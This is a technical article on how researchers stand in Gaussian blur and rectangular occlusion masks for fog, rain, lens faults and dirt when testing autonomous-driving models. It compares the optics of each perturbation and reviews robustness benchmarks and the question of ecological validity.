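# Gaussian blur and occlusion as stand-ins for rain, fog and sensor degradation in tests of driving models

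## How driving models are tested with altered images, and what ecological validity means

Fully or partly self-driving cars usually carry cameras, and in many of them a neural network computes from the images where the car should go next. Rain, fog, a dirty lens or a failing sensor can degrade those images. Waiting for bad weather is slow, and driving through it with an unproven system is dangerous, so researchers often take images recorded in good conditions and degrade them with software. Two of the easiest methods are Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and occlusion, which covers part of the image, often with a black rectangle.

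A minimal test needs one camera frame, such as a city street with a car ahead that has its brake lights on. The tester makes two copies, blurs one, and paints a black rectangle over the car in the other. The driving model then plans a path for each of the three images, with the same speed reading and route instruction each time. It might slow down behind the car in the original, plan almost the same path for the blurred copy, and continue at full speed for the copy with the car covered.

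After blurring an image or covering part of it with a rectangle, a tester might conclude that the model can cope with fog, or that it was braking because of something under the rectangle. Both interpretations are common, but they need quite different evidence.

In this literature, a perturbation is any deliberate, controlled change to a model's input image. A corruption is a perturbation intended to imitate weather or a camera fault.

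### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

Early automated cars were modular. Engineers built and tuned separate components to find lanes and vehicles, predict how the vehicles would move, plan a path, and control the steering and pedals. End-to-end models replaced many of these components with a single network that learns to turn sensor input directly into actions. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, describes two later developments. The first was hybrids in which a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) gives the driving network occasional suggestions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) came next and join the two more tightly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a VLA as a vision-language model with an added part that predicts actions. Some VLAs also write out reasons for their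 actions.

In *Lost in Fog*, for example, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) gave Alpamayo R1, a VLA with 10 billion parameters, views from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model returned 64 waypoints, ten per second for the next 6.4 seconds, and a short sentence of explanation. The car's speed, acceleration and heading are called ego status when a planner receives them as numbers. They matter for any test with altered images because blurring the camera images doesn't change them.

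The tester can then use the model's output in an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path that a human driver took in the recording, and the next frame comes from the recording whatever the model decided. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car, normally in a simulator. If a blurred lane marking makes the model steer slightly left for half a second, an open-loop test records a small error and starts again from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, the car is now nearer the line, the next image shows an unfamiliar angle, and the error may grow or the model may correct it. Closed-loop tests therefore show the consequences of an error more realistically, but they mostly depend on rendered images, which are often less realistic than the photographs that open-loop tests can use.

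Each kind of test has its own measures. For models that assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, the usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true label assign to that class by the number that either one does. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800 pixels as car, 700 of them correctly, the score is 700/1,100, or about 0.64. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes.

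For planned paths, the commonest open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between planned and recorded positions:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the recorded one, and $T$ is the number of steps. On clean images, Alpamayo R1 had an ADE of 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for a baseline that continued straight at the recorded speed. ADE can miss the effect of a perturbation, because a corrupted image can move the planned path from one side of the recorded path to the other without changing the ADE. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore also report how far the model's path moves from its own clean-image path. They compute this as a single norm over the whole path, so their 5 m threshold corresponds to a typical shift of only about 0.6 m per waypoint.

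Collision rate is the share of planned paths or simulated drives in which the car would hit something. Success rate, used in closed-loop tests, is the share of routes the car finishes without a failure.

### Where the standard corruptions come from

Most of these tests derive from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for object recognition, not driving. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to the validation photographs of ImageNet. Each type came at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test. The five levels became a convention that is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, uses only the first four, because at the fifth the object is often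 no longer visible.

Gaussian blur, which many testers now use first, comes from a small extra set for checking models during development, not from the main set of 15. The extra set also includes "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens. The four blurs in the main set imitate poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera rushing towards its subject.

A severity level is an algorithm setting, so level 3 fog does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres. The authors describe the range of levels as "negligible to pulverizing". Later work sometimes attaches physical units or drops the levels. Priyadershi and Frtunikj match their two fog settings to visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead draws a severity at random for each image, with fog opacity between 0.4 and 0.8 and a horizontal motion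 blur 15 to 34 pixels wide.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also gave a definition that separates this whole line of work from adversarial testing. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a set of corruptions $C$, they define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

The corruptions $c$ enter this average with weights that approximate how often each occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

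$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the small change $\delta$, within a budget $b$, that most harms the particular model being tested. People call non-adversarial changes "natural" perturbations. The word describes how the tester chose the change, not how it looks. A black rectangle at a random position is natural in this sense, even though no lens produces one. If the tester tries every position and keeps the one that makes the car swerve, the same rectangle is adversarial.

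Priyadershi and Frtunikj kept to natural perturbations because fog and glare occur in routine driving while optimised attacks remain largely academic, because road-vehicle safety standards address operating conditions, and because others can easily reproduce a fixed formula. These are good reasons, but passing such a test shows only that a model can handle the particular images generated for it, and a very similar image may be much harder for it. An adversarial failure proves that a bad image exists but doesn't show whether any car will ever encounter it.

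The score that ImageNet-C reports also differs from the definition of corruption robustness, because it leaves out how often each corruption occurs in the real world. For each type of corruption, the benchmark adds up a model's error rates at five severities and divides by the sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. It then averages the results for the 15 types with equal weight. Frost on the lens therefore counts as much as a change in daylight, and each severity is counted once, however rare it is outside. The score is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it provides no basis for estimating how often a model will fail in use.

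Testers also choose which real-world condition a corruption stands for. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests agents that operate appliances, using Gaussian blur to stand for "motion blur or defocusing" and eight black patches to stand for clutter blocking the view. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, "lens occlusion" instead consists of two to four ellipses filled with a strongly blurred copy of the scene. In the household study, the strongest blur cut the success rate of one model, Gemini-3-Flash, from 55.0% to 38.5%, but the test does not show whether a shaky camera would have the same effect. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) reviewed the literature and built a software library of perturbations. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, they concede that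 many of these perturbations do not represent any effect of weather.

### Ecological validity

What is in doubt here is usually called ecological validity, a term from psychology, where it has had a troubled history. Egon Brunswik coined it in the mid-twentieth century with a narrow meaning. As Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. For example, red light at the rear of a car is a cue that the car is braking, and the cue's ecological validity is how reliably the light accompanies braking on actual roads.

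Brunswik used a different term, representative design, for the problem of generalising results beyond the laboratory. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that researchers may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled. Brunswik complained that psychologists followed this rule for their subjects but ignored it for everything else. Hammond's example is research on how accurately people judge one another's character. An experimenter would recruit from 50 to several hundred judges, have them all assess the same person, a sample of one, and then report on how well people judge people.

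Tests with synthetic weather follow the same pattern. *Lost in Fog* used 1,996 driving clips, a respectable sample of traffic situations, but generated its dense fog with one formula at one setting. By Hammond's rule, the results generalize to other clips with that fog added, but extending them to fog on a motorway at night requires a further argument.

Over the decades the two terms merged, and "ecological validity" came to mean that an experiment resembles, or generalises to, the real world. Hammond called this a corruption of both ideas and thought "real world" an absurd phrase, since nobody says what it includes. In driving research, Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007) objected when colleagues used the term for a simulator's ability to reproduce natural driving. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, accepts both uses because, he argues, an experiment can only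 be as valid as the cues in it.

In its newer sense, ecological validity is the degree to which a test's conditions and results carry over to the conditions in which people will use the system. Kihlstrom seems right that this sense will last. But the complaint that it is vague is reasonable, and Holleman and colleagues suggest naming the specific context, as in "cake-baking attention" rather than attention in the real world. For a driving model, the context might be something like heavy rain after dark, with drops on the lens, at motorway speed.

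Even with the context named, someone who calls a blurred image an ecologically valid test of driving in fog may be making any of these claims:

1. The image looks like fog.
2. Images like it occur in real driving about as often, and about as strongly, as they do in the test.
3. A model's score on such images predicts its score in real fog.

Ecological validity involves resemblance, representativeness and prediction. People usually check by eye whether altered images resemble real ones, which is weak evidence because a network may rely on fine texture or faint contrast that a human viewer never notices. Checking whether the test conditions are representative takes weather records and fleet data. The only direct way to check whether synthetic scores predict performance in real fog is to test the same models there. The synthetic scores might match the real ones in absolute terms, or they might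 only rank the models in the same order. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but not for deciding whether either is safe.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A fog image can look real to any human viewer and still not predict how a model will perform in real fog, for instance because the developer trained the model on the same fog algorithm. A crude perturbation that doesn't resemble any weather can rank models correctly if the models that do well on it also do well in rain. A test can include every kind of weather in its true proportions and render each of them badly. Clinical psychology has long treated prediction as a separate question. In the assessment of brain injury, ecological validity mostly means how well a test predicts trouble with everyday tasks, such as cooking or shopping. Papers on driving models often support the first claim with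 a few sample pictures but present conclusions that would require evidence for the third.

### Two uses for the same altered image

The discussion so far concerns the altered image as a proxy, an inexpensive synthetic test whose score is supposed to predict performance under the real condition. Most of the objections above don't apply when the image is used as a causal probe, which changes one input, holds all the others fixed, and checks whether the output depends on it. Hammond reports that many experimental psychologists told Brunswik they had no wish to generalise and only wanted to find out what happens under the conditions they had chosen, in order to test a hypothesis. Hammond regarded this as an impasse, but for driving models it describes a useful experiment. The black rectangle over the braking car is a probe of this kind, and it need not resemble anything on a road, provided that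 nothing else changed between the two runs.

Many VLAs choose their output partly at random, so the same frame can produce two different paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, clean or perturbed, so that a difference between two paths comes from the image. But the rectangle that covers a car also adds a hard-edged black shape that the model has probably never seen, and the path could change because of that shape rather than the car's absence.

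Testers can interpret the same result in opposite ways, depending on which of the two uses they have in mind. In the example from the start, blurring the frame left the planned path almost unchanged. That is reassuring to a tester who wants a proxy for fog, but worrying to one who wants to know whether the planner uses its cameras at all, because a model that steered by ego status alone would have produced the same path.

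## What Gaussian blur does to an image, compared with fog, rain and poor focus

Blur and fog damage an image in mostly different ways, although a tester who substitutes a blurred frame for a foggy one assumes the damage is similar. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, while fog mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog itself, and this effect increases with the object's distance from the camera.

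### How blur removes detail

In Gaussian blur, the weights of the average around each pixel follow a bell curve in two dimensions:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. All three are in pixels. The weights form a grid called a kernel and add up to one, so blurring leaves the average brightness of the image unchanged.

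Stripes show most clearly what blur takes away. A blurred pattern of light and dark stripes keeps its position and spacing, and only the difference between light and dark shrinks. If the pattern has spatial frequency $f$ (one divided by its period in pixels), the share of its contrast that survives is

$$\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2)$$

This is a special case of the modulation transfer function, which lens engineers use to describe sharpness. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) derive that function from the point spread function, the pattern into which a camera spreads the light of a single point. They take the magnitude of the pattern's Fourier transform and scale it to equal one at zero frequency. For Gaussian blur the pattern is a bell curve, and the Fourier transform of a bell curve is another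 bell curve, which gives the formula.

With $\sigma$ = 3 pixels, stripes with a 40-pixel period ($f$ = 0.025) keep about 90% of their contrast, those with a 16-pixel period keep half, and those with an 8-pixel period keep about 6%. So a moderate blur barely changes the outline of a nearby van but erases the small lettering on its doors.

The strength of a blur also depends on the size of the image. If a tester blurs a frame with $\sigma$ = 3 and then shrinks it to a third of its width for the network, the network receives an image with a blur of about $\sigma$ = 1. A value of $\sigma$ is hard to interpret unless the tester also gives the resolution.

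Software blur also reduces the sensor's random noise, because it averages neighboring pixels. With $\sigma$ = 3, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to about 9% of its original level. In a real camera, fog or a badly focused lens affects the light before the sensor adds its noise, so the detail fades but the noise stays. A network that copes with software blur may therefore do worse on a real image that has lost the same amount of detail.

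### An early test on steering networks

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to test driving networks systematically with blur, fog and rain effects. The researchers tested three networks that compute a steering angle from camera images. The networks had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition held by Udacity, an online school. The researchers blurred images with four standard filters, one of them Gaussian, mostly using small kernels 3 to 7 pixels across. They made fog and rain by stacking Adobe Photoshop filters.

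They had no record of how a human would steer in the altered scenes. They therefore assumed that the correct angle stays about the same when only the weather changes, and counted an error whenever a network broke this rule:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered version, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the mean squared error on the original images. The factor $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation, which lets them look for faults without knowing the right answer for every input.

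At $\lambda$ = 5, the three networks made these errors:

| Network | Blur | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 3 | 650 | 201 |
| Epoch | 27 | 64 | 135 |
| Rambo | 11 | 27 | 4,112 |
| Total | 41 | 741 | 4,448 |

The totals are not a fair comparison of fog and blur, even though fog appears a hundred times worse. For blur and the other simple changes, Tian and colleagues kept only settings that left the average error within 0.03 of its original value. They wanted to exclude changes so drastic that the correct steering angle would change too, but this filter also excludes any blur strong enough to make steering worse overall. They applied no such filter to fog and rain.

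The rows are more informative. Chauffeur made the fewest errors under blur but by far the most in rain, while Rambo did well in rain and very badly in fog. Choosing a network for wet weather by its blur score would therefore have led to the wrong choice, although a difference of 3 against 11 is weak evidence.

The researchers also retrained Epoch on some of the fog and rain images. Its error on the remaining fog images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and on the remaining rain images from 0.13 to 0.07. The same Photoshop recipe produced the retraining and test images, so the result shows that the network can learn the recipe. The researchers acknowledge that their images may not match real weather exactly, because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

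*DeepTest* classes blur, fog and rain together as convolutions, operations that combine each pixel with its neighbours. That may describe its Photoshop filters, but real fog does not work this way.

### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from an object out of the camera's line of sight. They also scatter daylight from all around into it. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, adds up the two effects. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it to add fog to clear driving images:

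$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

For each pixel, $J$ is its value in the clear image, $I$ is its value in the foggy one, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog, called atmospheric light. The transmission $t$ is the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the object's distance $d$, at a rate $\beta$ that depends on how thick the fog is.

Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance at which transmission has dropped to 5%. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $\beta \approx 3/V$, so fog with a visibility of 100 m, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose for their dense fog, has a $\beta$ of about 0.03 per metre. Transmission through it is about 55% at 20 m, 22% at 50 m and 1% at 150 m.

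On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose a tyre with brightness 0.05 stands on a road with brightness 0.35, in fog with $A$ = 0.75. At 50 m the camera records about 0.59 for the tyre and 0.66 for the road, so both are pale grey and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.07. At 150 m the difference is about 0.003, which is less than one step in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels. Blur would leave the middle of a large tyre as dark as before.

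In the formula for fog, the outline of a lorry and the rivets on its side lose the same share of their contrast at a given distance. Gaussian blur removes more contrast from fine detail than from coarse detail, regardless of distance, so an 8-pixel pattern loses 94% of its contrast whether it is 5 m or 500 m away.

Distance does matter for blur in an indirect way, because distant objects cover fewer pixels. This makes the two look more alike than the formulas suggest, at least for small things. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for which a pedestrian's head, 20 cm across, spans 10 pixels at 20 m and 4 pixels at 50 m. The following table treats the head and the back of a lorry as plain squares and gives the contrast that remains at their centres:

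| Distance | Either object, fog with 100 m visibility | Head (20 cm), blur with σ = 3 | Lorry (2.5 m), blur with σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| 50 m | 22% | 25% | 100% |
| 150 m | 1% | 3% | 99% |

Blur is a tolerable imitation of fog for the head beyond about 50 m, but it is useless for the lorry. At 150 m, real fog would hide the lorry completely, while the blurred image still shows a large dark block in the right place, and a planner could brake for it in time. A blur test therefore leaves out the most dangerous effect of fog, which is that a large obstacle can become visible late.

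### What the fog model needs, and where blur does better

To apply Koschmieder's law, the software needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Errors in the distances produce odd-looking fog. Mohamed and Huang found that a method that fills in the gaps between laser measurements could place the sky at 40 to 50 m, which leaves it far too clear. They switched to a network that estimates depth from the image alone. Its typical error at short range was larger (3.9 m compared with 1.9 m), but it put the sky far enough away for the fog to hide it.

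Simulated fog should also match the colour of real fog, which looks grey or white because its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of light and scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured the colour of fog in over 2,000 daytime photographs from two datasets. The red, green and blue values were nearly equal, and the average brightness was about 0.64 in one set and 0.85 in the other. Some older methods take the colour from a clear blue sky and produce blue fog.

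These refinements made the images much more convincing to people. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 participants pairs of foggy images, one from their method and one from an earlier dataset, and participants judged the new one more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when the researchers trained object detectors on each kind of fog, using the same depth estimates for both, they found no significant difference in performance on real foggy images. Images that look more realistic to people may therefore be no better for testing driving models.

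The basic model assumes equally thick fog everywhere and an even brightness $A$. It also assumes that light from an object either travels straight to the camera or becomes part of the uniform grey. In thick fog, some of a lamp's light bounces off several droplets and reaches the camera from a slightly different direction, which is why street lamps and headlights have halos. Blur can produce a halo, but Koschmieder's law can't because it treats each pixel separately. Blur is therefore a somewhat better stand-in for fog at night, when much of what a driver sees is lamps and there is no bright sky to provide an even $A$.

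Even so, a Gaussian has the wrong shape for a halo. In fog, unscattered light still forms a sharp image of the lamp, and scattered light forms a wide, faint glow around it. Gaussian blur smears the sharp image too. A better imitation would keep the sharp image and add a faint, widely blurred copy, with a spread that depends on the lamp's distance and the fog's thickness.

Blurring a finished image also makes the glow around bright lamps too dim. A camera records a lamp 100 times brighter than the sensor's saturation level as plain white. In real fog, a point in the halo that receives 1% of that lamp's light would also be white. Blurring the image spreads only the recorded white, so the same point receives 1% of white, which is almost invisible.

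### Rain has several parts

Rain changes an image in more ways than fog does, and some of these changes add fine detail that was not in the scene, whereas blur removes detail. A raindrop 2 mm across falls at roughly 6.5 m/s, so in an exposure of a hundredth of a second it leaves a streak about 6 cm long. Drops near the camera appear as thin lines across the picture.

Further away, each drop covers less than a pixel, and thousands of them merge into a haze. The fog model describes this haze reasonably well, usually with a smaller $\beta$.

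Water on the road darkens the asphalt and makes it reflective. Brake lights and shop signs appear a second time, upside down and stretched towards the camera, and glare can hide the lane markings. Blur can't imitate these effects, because the reflected lights are new objects in the image. Drops on the windscreen or lens cover and distort parts of the view, so they are closer to partial occlusion than to blur.

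Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, published a recipe that shows how much it takes to make a clear photograph look rainy, even roughly. Their software:

1. removes 60% of the colour saturation;
2. shifts the remaining colour towards blue;
3. lowers the brightness evenly;
4. darkens the image again with a gamma correction, which changes the mid-tones most;
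5. draws up to three groups of 100 to 500 short, semi-transparent slanted lines as streaks;
6. adds small, soft-edged blobs as drops on the windscreen;
7. applies Gaussian blur;
8. swaps pixels at random within a radius of 4 pixels, an effect known as glass blur.

Gaussian blur is one of the recipe's eight steps. The fog recipe leaves it out and instead fades the colours, adds a blue tint and overlays 2,000 semi-transparent bright spots. Neither recipe accounts for distance, and the blue tint fits poorly with the nearly neutral fog that Mohamed and Huang measured.

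The rain recipe also lacks wet-road reflections. Shapiro and colleagues produced those with a diffusion model, a network that generates whole images, which they chose partly because it renders reflections well.

They fine-tuned a segmentation network on clear images and then on clear images plus the output of their simple recipes for fog, rain, snow and night. On real photographs of rain, the recipes raised the mIoU from 78.7% to 79.5%. Training on real bad-weather images raised it to 82.4%, so the recipes achieved a bit under a quarter of the gain from real images. On fog, the score went from 83.5% to 83.3% with the recipes, compared with 85.5% after training on real images. A recipe that improves training little could still be useful for testing, but these results do suggest that eight steps leave out much of what makes real rain hard.

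Some recent driving benchmarks test weather and blur separately. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with six kinds of sensor corruption, each at three severities. It simulates fog, snow and rain by blending an extra layer into the image and adjusting brightness and contrast, and it treats motion blur as a separate condition. Each model therefore gets separate scores for blur and fog, so the blur score doesn't have to serve as a proxy for performance in fog.

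### Poor focus and wet glass

Gaussian blur is a better match for faults in the camera. An out-of-focus lens spreads the light from each point over its neighbours, which is a convolution, as Gaussian blur is. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, point out that for automotive lenses the blur stops changing with distance beyond several metres. A single kernel is therefore a fair approximation for everything past that range.

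Condensation and a thin film of water on the glass affect the light from a car at 10 m and from one at 100 m in the same way, so a blur that ignores distance can imitate them. Blur reproduces only part of their effect, though. Condensation also scatters stray light across the picture and makes it paler, and a film of water is uneven, so it bends the image in some places and smears it in others. A patch of mist in one corner of the windscreen needs a blur that covers only that corner.

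Even for simple defocus, a Gaussian blur of equal width can also produce a quite different image, because its kernel has a different shape. An out-of-focus point becomes a disk, because the light passes through a round opening. A disk with a radius of 6 pixels has the same standard deviation as a Gaussian with $\sigma$ = 3. For coarse stripes with a 40-pixel period, both blurs leave about 89% of the contrast. For stripes with an 8-pixel period, the Gaussian leaves 6%, while the disk leaves about 12% but swaps light and dark, which a Gaussian never does. Whether such reversals matter to a driving model is an open question.

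### Real lenses and windscreens

The blur from a real lens matches neither the disk nor the Gaussian exactly. Lens errors, called aberrations, can stretch a point into a line (astigmatism), give it a comet-like tail (coma) or pull it into a three-cornered star (trefoil). The pattern often differs between red, green and blue light, and changes from the centre of the image to the edge. Müller and colleagues note that car makers buy cameras under heavy cost pressure, that production tolerances add to the errors, and that heat can worsen them during use.

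The OpticsBench benchmark tests whether the shape of a lens's blur matters to neural networks. It represents each aberration with Zernike polynomials, a set of standard shapes for the way a lens distorts a light wave, and calculates the resulting blur kernel for each colour. Each kernel is then resized to match the disk-shaped defocus kernel from ImageNet-C. The match was checked by comparing the kernels' modulation transfer functions in four directions and by looking at blurred test charts. Differences in accuracy should therefore come mainly from the shape of the blur rather than its amount.

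They ran 70 image classifiers on a million ImageNet pictures blurred with four groups of aberrations at five severities. If the disk were a good proxy, the networks that did best on it would also do best on the other shapes. Kendall's rank correlation measures this as the share of network pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.276, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the two tests put roughly 36% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

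In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, the standard network DenseNet161 classified 79% of the clean images correctly. At the highest blur severity, its accuracy fell to 14% with the disk, 12% with astigmatism and 21% with either coma or trefoil.

Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the same network on images blurred with their optical kernels, but not with the disk. At the middle severity, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points under astigmatism, 18 under the disk and 18 under Gaussian blur. The training helped the network handle blur in general, and helped more with the particular shapes it had seen.

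One result from this experiment supports using blur as a proxy for weather. Accuracy on ImageNet-C's synthetic fog rose by 13 points, although the network had seen no fog in training. The gains were smaller on motion blur (7 points), spatter (6) and snow (3). This may be because blur and fog both remove fine texture, forcing a network to rely on larger shapes. But ImageNet-C adds fog without regard to distance, so the result doesn't extend to the way real fog hides a lorry until it is close.

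OpticsBench is limited as evidence about driving because its images are small photographs of single objects, it uses one kernel for the whole picture, and it tests each aberration separately when real lenses mix them. Müller and colleagues also compared their kernels with a disk and did not rank the networks against a Gaussian. But a Gaussian is also round and blurs all colours equally, so there is little reason to expect it to predict the effect of a lopsided, coloured blur much better than a disk does.

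There is less evidence from driving images, and it is more mixed. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) lists an experiment on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. A simulated three-element lens reduced the average precision of object detection from 61% to between 54% and 55%. Simplified versions of the lens model gave almost the same result, which suggests the exact kernel may matter less for an average score when the blur is mild. In another experiment in the survey, six detectors mostly scored slightly better on images with half a wavelength of simulated aberration than on the originals.

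Many cars carry their front camera behind the windscreen, which is curved and acts as a weak lens. Manufacturers can't control its curvature and thickness precisely over the small area in front of the camera. Wolf and colleagues, two of them from the Volkswagen group, describe a common way this causes problems, in which a developer trains a network on images from a roof-mounted camera and then installs it in a car whose camera looks through the windscreen. They cite earlier work in which windscreen aberrations reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by up to ten percent.

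In their own study, they measured how a sample windscreen distorts light, calculated its point spread function, and applied simulated aberrations to images for two segmentation networks. The networks performed worse on these images, and the results suggest that current optical requirements may be insufficient. The traditional requirement limits only the windscreen's refractive power, or how strongly it acts as a lens. Some suppliers now also specify how much contrast must remain at half the Nyquist frequency, which corresponds to stripes with a 4-pixel period.

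By that specification, many blur tests are far from a working camera. A Gaussian with $\sigma$ = 1 leaves 29% of the contrast at a 4-pixel period, and one with $\sigma$ = 3 leaves almost none. Müller and colleagues likewise regard their stronger kernels as an upper limit on what real lenses do to a whole image. They make an exception for small objects, because a lens that otherwise looks acceptable can remove that much detail from a pedestrian who covers only a few tens of pixels.

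## What a rectangular mask does, compared with dirt, raindrops and camera faults

Gaussian blur weakens fine detail across the whole image. A rectangular mask destroys everything in one region and leaves the rest exactly as it was, which makes it an obvious stand-in for mud on a lens or a broken camera. In its simplest form, each pixel keeps its original value or takes a fixed fill value:

$$I' = I\odot(1-M) + c\,M$$

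Here $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is the masked one, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $c$ is the fill value, usually black. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside.

A tester who uses this formula still has to choose the number of rectangles, their size and position, what fills them, and whether their edges are hard or soft. In video, the mask can stay in one place or move to a new position in every frame. With several cameras, the tester can mask one or all of them.

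A rectangle of 400 by 300 pixels covers about 6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. It may not affect a driving model's output if it covers only sky, but may change it substantially if it hides the car ahead, so "6% occlusion" is a poor description of how hard a test is.

### How black rectangles came to stand for dirt

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early example in driving, tested three steering networks based on a design by the chip maker Nvidia. Its software altered an image step by step until the networks disagreed, on the reasoning that at least one of them must then be wrong. To keep the altered images plausible, the software could make only three kinds of change: lighten or darken the whole image, change the pixels inside one small rectangle to represent a blocked camera, or add many tiny black rectangles to represent dirt on the lens.

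These masks were adversarial. The software calculated which pixel changes would increase the disagreement, and it could put the rectangle anywhere. It filled the single rectangle with whatever pattern the calculation produced, rather than with black. To simulate dirt, it could only darken the chosen patches.

*DeepXplore* also gives no error rate for dirt. Starting from 2,000 images, the software found more than 1,700 disagreements for each of the three driving networks, all by changing the brightness. Pei and colleagues used the two kinds of occlusion only to produce example pictures.

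Two papers from the same year made random masks popular for a different purpose, training better image classifiers. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, placed a square at a random position in each training image. When the square hides a dog's head, the network has to learn from the legs and fur. On a standard set of photographs 32 pixels wide, a square of 16 by 16 pixels cut one network's error rate from 4.7% to 4.0%. The size of the square mattered more than its shape, and the method worked well only if the square could extend past the edge of the image, which left most of some images visible.

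In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), Zhong, Zheng and colleagues varied the mask's shape too. They left about half of the training images unchanged and covered between 2% and 40% of each of the others with a rectangle, which could be anything from wide to tall.

Both papers are about objects that hide other objects, and neither claims to imitate dirt. A hard edge suits that purpose, because when a parked van 10 m away hides half of a pedestrian 15 m away, both are in focus and the boundary between them is sharp.

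Zhong and colleagues also compared fill values. Their network misclassified 5.17% of test images when trained without erasing, 4.31% when trained with rectangles of random noise, 4.35% with the average colour, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white. The rectangles were applied in training rather than testing, but the results show that the choice of fill affects networks.

The fill colour can also change by accident. Many networks receive images with the average colour already subtracted, so a value of zero means average rather than black. DeVries and Taylor recommend this subtraction for Cutout. Setting a region to zero produces a black rectangle if done before the subtraction and a dull grey one if done after.

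Training with masks makes a network more accurate on masked images. When Zhong and colleagues covered half of each test image with random noise, the error rate was 75% for the ordinary network and 56% for the one trained with erasing. But rectangles of the same noise had appeared throughout the second network's training, so its gain, like that of the retrained network in *DeepTest*, may not extend to anything else, such as mud.

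### Why dirt on a lens has no sharp edge

A pencil held just in front of one eye looks like a soft, see-through shadow when that eye is focused on a distant wall. Dirt on a camera lens has a similar effect on the image. Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a bundle as wide as the aperture, the opening that admits light, and the lens focuses the whole bundle onto one pixel. A speck of dirt blocks part of the bundle, so the pixel is dimmer but still shows the correct part of the scene.

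*3D Scene-Camera Representation with Joint Camera Photometric Optimization* (2025) applies the standard formula for defocus to contamination on a lens. A point at distance $h$ from the lens spreads into a disk on the sensor with radius

$$R = \frac{1}{2}fD\,\frac{|h-F|}{h(F-f)}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, $D$ is the diameter of the aperture and $F$ is the distance at which the camera is focused. A driving camera focuses far away, so $F$ is much larger than both $h$ and $f$, and the diameter of the disk is close to $fD/h$. Dividing by the focal length turns this into an angle of $D/h$ radians.

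A spot of dirt on a protective window 20 mm in front of a 2 mm aperture has an edge blurred over 2/20 = 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so the change from clear to fully covered takes about 180 pixels, compared with one pixel at the edge of a rectangular mask.

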